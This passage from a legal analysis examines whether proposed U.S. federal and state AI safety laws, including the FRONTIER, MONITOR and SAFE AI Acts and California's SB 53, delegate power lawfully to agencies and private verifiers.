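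This is a good answer to the delegation objection as it applies to developers. The coal producers of 1935 faced a new tax if they stayed out, but a developer that declined Ball's offer would face the same liability as before. If the potential damages ran into billions of dollars, nearly every developer might join, and a challenger could call that pressure compulsion. But the challenger would have trouble identifying a penalty, because the government would not have made staying out more expensive.

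The opt-in is a weaker answer to objections from third parties. Suppose a private body certifies a model, and a customer uses the model to shut down a hospital's computers. The hospital might otherwise have sued the developer for negligence, but the certificate blocks the claim. The hospital never opted in, and the body that issued the certificate may depend on developers' fees.

Legislatures can limit such claims. In 1978, the Supreme Court upheld a federal cap on damages for nuclear accidents. But Congress wrote that cap itself, whereas here a private body would decide which developers received protection. A careful statute would therefore set the conditions for a certificate and let an agency approve the certifier's standards and refuse or withdraw certificates. Congress could reduce the problem further by making certification only evidence of reasonable care, which the hospital could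 try to rebut in court.

### Who sets the thresholds under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act is the federal bill that comes closest to a regulatory market. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan and four colleagues from both parties sponsored the original bill, which went to committee on 23 July 2026 (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, praised the bill for creating a "competitive market of independent verifiers".

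The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets the first thresholds in the statute. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise these thresholds by regulation, after public notice and comment. The Under Secretary would have to choose the thresholds "best calculated" to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and to exclude the rest. The bill lists factors to consider, including better algorithms and hardware, training costs, inflation and the effect on companies. The Under Secretary would review the thresholds at least every two years and publish the reasons for raising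 them or keeping them unchanged.

This mandate would very probably satisfy the intelligible principle test, because the bill defines catastrophic risk in some detail. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also happen in one of the listed ways, such as through help with a biological weapon or a model's escape from its developer's control. Gorsuch might accept much of the mandate as fact-finding, since Congress would have chosen the harm. He could still object to the instruction to consider the effect on companies, because the bill does not indicate how much weight to give that effect.

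The power has a serious gap, because the Under Secretary could only increase the thresholds. If better algorithms let a developer build a dangerous model with 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the official could not lower the threshold to cover it. The criteria require the official to consider that kind of progress, but a court would enforce the word "increase", and the law would not cover the developer until Congress amended it. An earlier federal draft from June gave officials even less power, because CAISI would only have suggested changes to the definitions, according to the Cato Institute.

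The July text also has a drafting error in the provision for raising the computing threshold, which refers to "subsection (l)" of the definitions even though the definitions are numbered. A judge would probably correct the mistake, because the definition of a frontier model is number 12 and "l" is the twelfth letter of the alphabet. Since *Loper Bright*, however, the agency could not count on courts to defer to its reading if a developer challenged it.

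The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary, and the Constitution lets a department head appoint only inferior officers. The July text gives the Secretary final authority over emergency orders but assigns the threshold regulations to the Under Secretary. A developer could argue that the Under Secretary is not an inferior officer because nobody can overrule the official on thresholds. The government would answer that the Secretary can dismiss the official and supervise the department's work, much as the health secretary supervises the medical panel. Congress could settle the question by adding a sentence that lets the Secretary reject any regulation.

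### What the private verifiers could do

Under the July text, each developer above a lower size threshold would choose its own capability limits in a published safety framework, subject to minimum requirements from the Under Secretary. No official would set a limit such as a score of 70. The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed private verifier to judge whether their precautions were adequate.

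The verifier would have to make a large value judgement, because the standard accepts precautions if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two honest verifiers could disagree about whether a model that speeds up cancer research justifies a small chance of helping someone start an epidemic. If their decisions were binding, private firms would make the central policy choice in the law.

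The drafters avoided this by making the verifier's conclusions advisory. The process for a regular report runs as follows:

1. The verifier reports to the developer and the Under Secretary at least every six months and recommends corrections.
2. The developer has 14 days to tell the verifier what it has done or will do about them.
3. The verifier has seven days to give an opinion on whether that is enough.
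4. The developer sends the opinion and its own report to the Under Secretary within 30 days of receiving the verifier's report.

A developer could face a fine of up to $1 million a day for failing to hire a verifier, denying the verifier access or not filing reports, but not merely for rejecting a recommendation. The US Attorney General or a participating state attorney general would have to seek the fine in court. If a verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The verifier's authority resembles the power to "recommend" action that Duncan contrasted with the Horseracing Authority's power to punish.

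A challenger would probably attack the rules that let verifiers demand a developer's unredacted records, staff time and systems, because Duncan counted private searches as enforcement. The government could answer that the developer chooses its verifier, may impose reasonable security rules, and pays nothing unless a public official sues and wins. These limits make the scheme much easier to defend than the Horseracing Authority.

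The licensing process could raise a smaller delegation problem. A verifier applying for a licence would have to show the Under Secretary its tests and its method for keeping them up to date. The Under Secretary would approve that method in advance, so the verifier might later adopt a test that no official had seen. If a law made the results binding, this would raise the same question as a law that adopts all future editions of a private standard. Under the July text the risk is low because the verifier only advises.

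Freedman also described the verifiers as "accountable for real-world outcomes", which the July text supports only in part. The Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out to have inadequate precautions, unless it had warned the developer and recommended adequate corrections. But injured people could sue a verifier over a catastrophe only for wilful misconduct, not for carelessness. The misconduct would have to have caused death or serious physical injury, and they would need clear and convincing evidence.

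### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The order would take effect as soon as the developer received it. The Secretary would have to describe the danger, set the conditions for lifting the order and explain how the developer could fix the problem. According to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, provisional orders would lapse after about 45 days, while final orders would last up to 90 days and could be renewed.

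The Supreme Court has upheld a similar power over drugs that pose an "imminent hazard", so the delegation itself looks safe, and a dispute over the meaning of "imminent" is more likely. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". A model might create a risk today of an attack that nobody could carry out for three years. The government could call that risk present, while the developer would argue that this reading makes the word "imminent" redundant. A judge would decide the question afresh.

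Suppose the Commerce Department published a test for dangerous capabilities and a developer's model scored 74. The Secretary could not issue an emergency order banning every model that scored above 70, because each order must name a developer and a model. The Secretary would have to apply the department's published methods to this model and explain in writing why the result showed an imminent danger. A score above 70 could be strong evidence of danger, but the developer could argue that its safeguards made the model safe to release.

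Trahan's November revision kept the broad structure, but Obernolte has not formally joined it. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, report that the revision adds a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors. A developer might dispute this risk more easily than the risk of a known weapon, because nobody has seen the harm happen. But courts accept reasonable predictions at the edge of science, so how well the government explains its prediction would matter a great deal.

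### The MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. It would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model, as Hashim and colleagues explain, and would rely on independent verification organisations for testing. Under an approval requirement, government delay hurts the developer, who has to wait for permission, whereas the FRONTIER Act allows a model to go on sale unless the Secretary acts.

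Private testing is riskier in such a system. If the government could approve a model only after a verifier had endorsed it, the verifier could keep the model off the market without any official making that decision. The tobacco growers' veto is a weak precedent for this, because it only kept a regulation from applying, while the verifier's refusal would stop a company from selling its product. The safest rule would let the government approve a model over a verifier's objection and require it to give its own reasons when it refuses approval.

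A statutory licence would give the government a stronger legal basis than its present practice does. The administration already licenses models informally, and a White House body called the SI Force has given developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. If the government tried to enforce that deadline under an old, general statute, a developer could argue that it needs clearer authorisation from Congress.

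The SAFE AI Act would rely much less on private judgement. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft soon afterwards. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before release or internal use. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Jacobs described this emergency power more narrowly, as covering a "serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

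Having a government body do the testing removes most of the private nondelegation problem but makes the wording of the mandate more important. The statute would need to define "unacceptably dangerous," because the phrase leaves open who must be in danger, of what, and how likely the harm must be. A definition like the FRONTIER Act's, with its figures for deaths and damage, would resolve most of that ambiguity.

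The draft would also let CAISI make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. This is a larger power than blocking one model, and under *Whitman* Congress must give more guidance when it grants more power, so a court would expect criteria for deciding when growth is too fast. Granting the power expressly would greatly help the government against a major questions challenge, but it would not satisfy the dissenters in *Consumers' Research* if CAISI had to balance safety against economic growth without further instructions.

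| Bill | Who tests models | How the government can stop a model | Main delegation question |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private verifiers | Emergency order | May a private verifier demand access to a company's records? |
| MONITOR Act | Private verification organisations | Refusal of approval | Can the government approve a model that a verifier rejects? |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators | Order blocking release, or emergency order | Has Congress defined unacceptable danger and excessive growth? |

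Developers could challenge final decisions under any of these bills through the Administrative Procedure Act, unless Congress provided otherwise. The SAFE AI Act's emergency power would begin almost immediately, but Hashim and colleagues point out that most of the Act's other measures would take 18 months to start.

A July bill text from the Office of Sen. Warner (2026) would establish an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board, in a section on testing frontier models before public release. The board's powers would determine whether it faces the same problems as the nine specialists. Its members might not be officers if it only arranged tests, but they almost certainly would be if models needed its approval for release.

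### California keeps the decision in the legislature

States have moved faster than Congress. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on safety frameworks, transparency and incident reporting for the most advanced models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The original FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in these areas, but none of the three bills now before Congress would override stronger state laws.

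Under California's SB 53, only the legislature can change the law's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Each year, starting by January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update definitions such as "frontier model". It must consider, among other things, whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them. Its recommendations have no legal effect unless legislators pass a new statute.

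This avoids almost every delegation objection but loses the speed that the Institute for Law & AI counts in favour of agency definitions. Legislators could keep more control without waiting for a full statute by letting the department adjust the figure within a range they set, for example between 10<sup>25</sup> and 10<sup>27</sup> operations. The department could then move the threshold down as well as up in response to better algorithms.

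Hashim and colleagues reported that California unveiled proposals in November for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors at AI companies. These may soon raise questions about how far the state can delegate its powers. California courts ask whether the legislature has settled the fundamental policy questions and given adequate direction for carrying out the policy. In *Gerawan Farming* (2017), the California Supreme Court upheld a law that let a mediator set the terms of a farm labour contract, partly because a state board could review the result. A law giving power to private AI monitors would have a good chance of being upheld if it included clear instructions and similar review.

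### Stricter rules in other states

State constitutions, not the federal nondelegation doctrine, govern how a state divides power among its own institutions. Some state courts are stricter about delegating power to private bodies than the US Supreme Court has been. The federal guarantee of due process also applies to states, so a board of self-interested competitors would be vulnerable to legal challenge in any state.

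Pennsylvania law once required doctors to rate injured workers' disabilities under the "most recent" edition of the American Medical Association's guides, and a low rating could limit a worker's benefits. In *Protz* (2017), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court struck down the provision because the association could change the law by publishing a new edition. The next year, legislators replaced it with a provision that named a particular edition. A Pennsylvania law that banned AI models scoring above 70 on the latest version of a private institute's test would probably fail for the same reason.

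Texas courts use a broader test. The state had let cotton growers set up a private foundation that could charge growers for eradicating the boll weevil, an insect that destroys cotton. In 1997 the Texas Supreme Court weighed eight factors and found the delegation too broad. The factors included whether a public agency meaningfully reviewed the foundation's decisions, whether the people affected had a say in them, and whether the foundation applied its rules to individuals. The court also considered financial conflicts, expertise and the clarity of the legislature's standards.

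If Texas made the nine specialists a private board, their expertise would weigh in favor of the delegation. Conflicts of interest would weigh against it if five of them worked for AI developers, and more heavily if the board could also fine a company whose model scored 74. An agency's formal approval would help less than it does under *Consumers' Research*, because a Texas judge would ask whether the agency's review was meaningful. An agency that had never rejected a score or repeated a test would struggle to show that it was.
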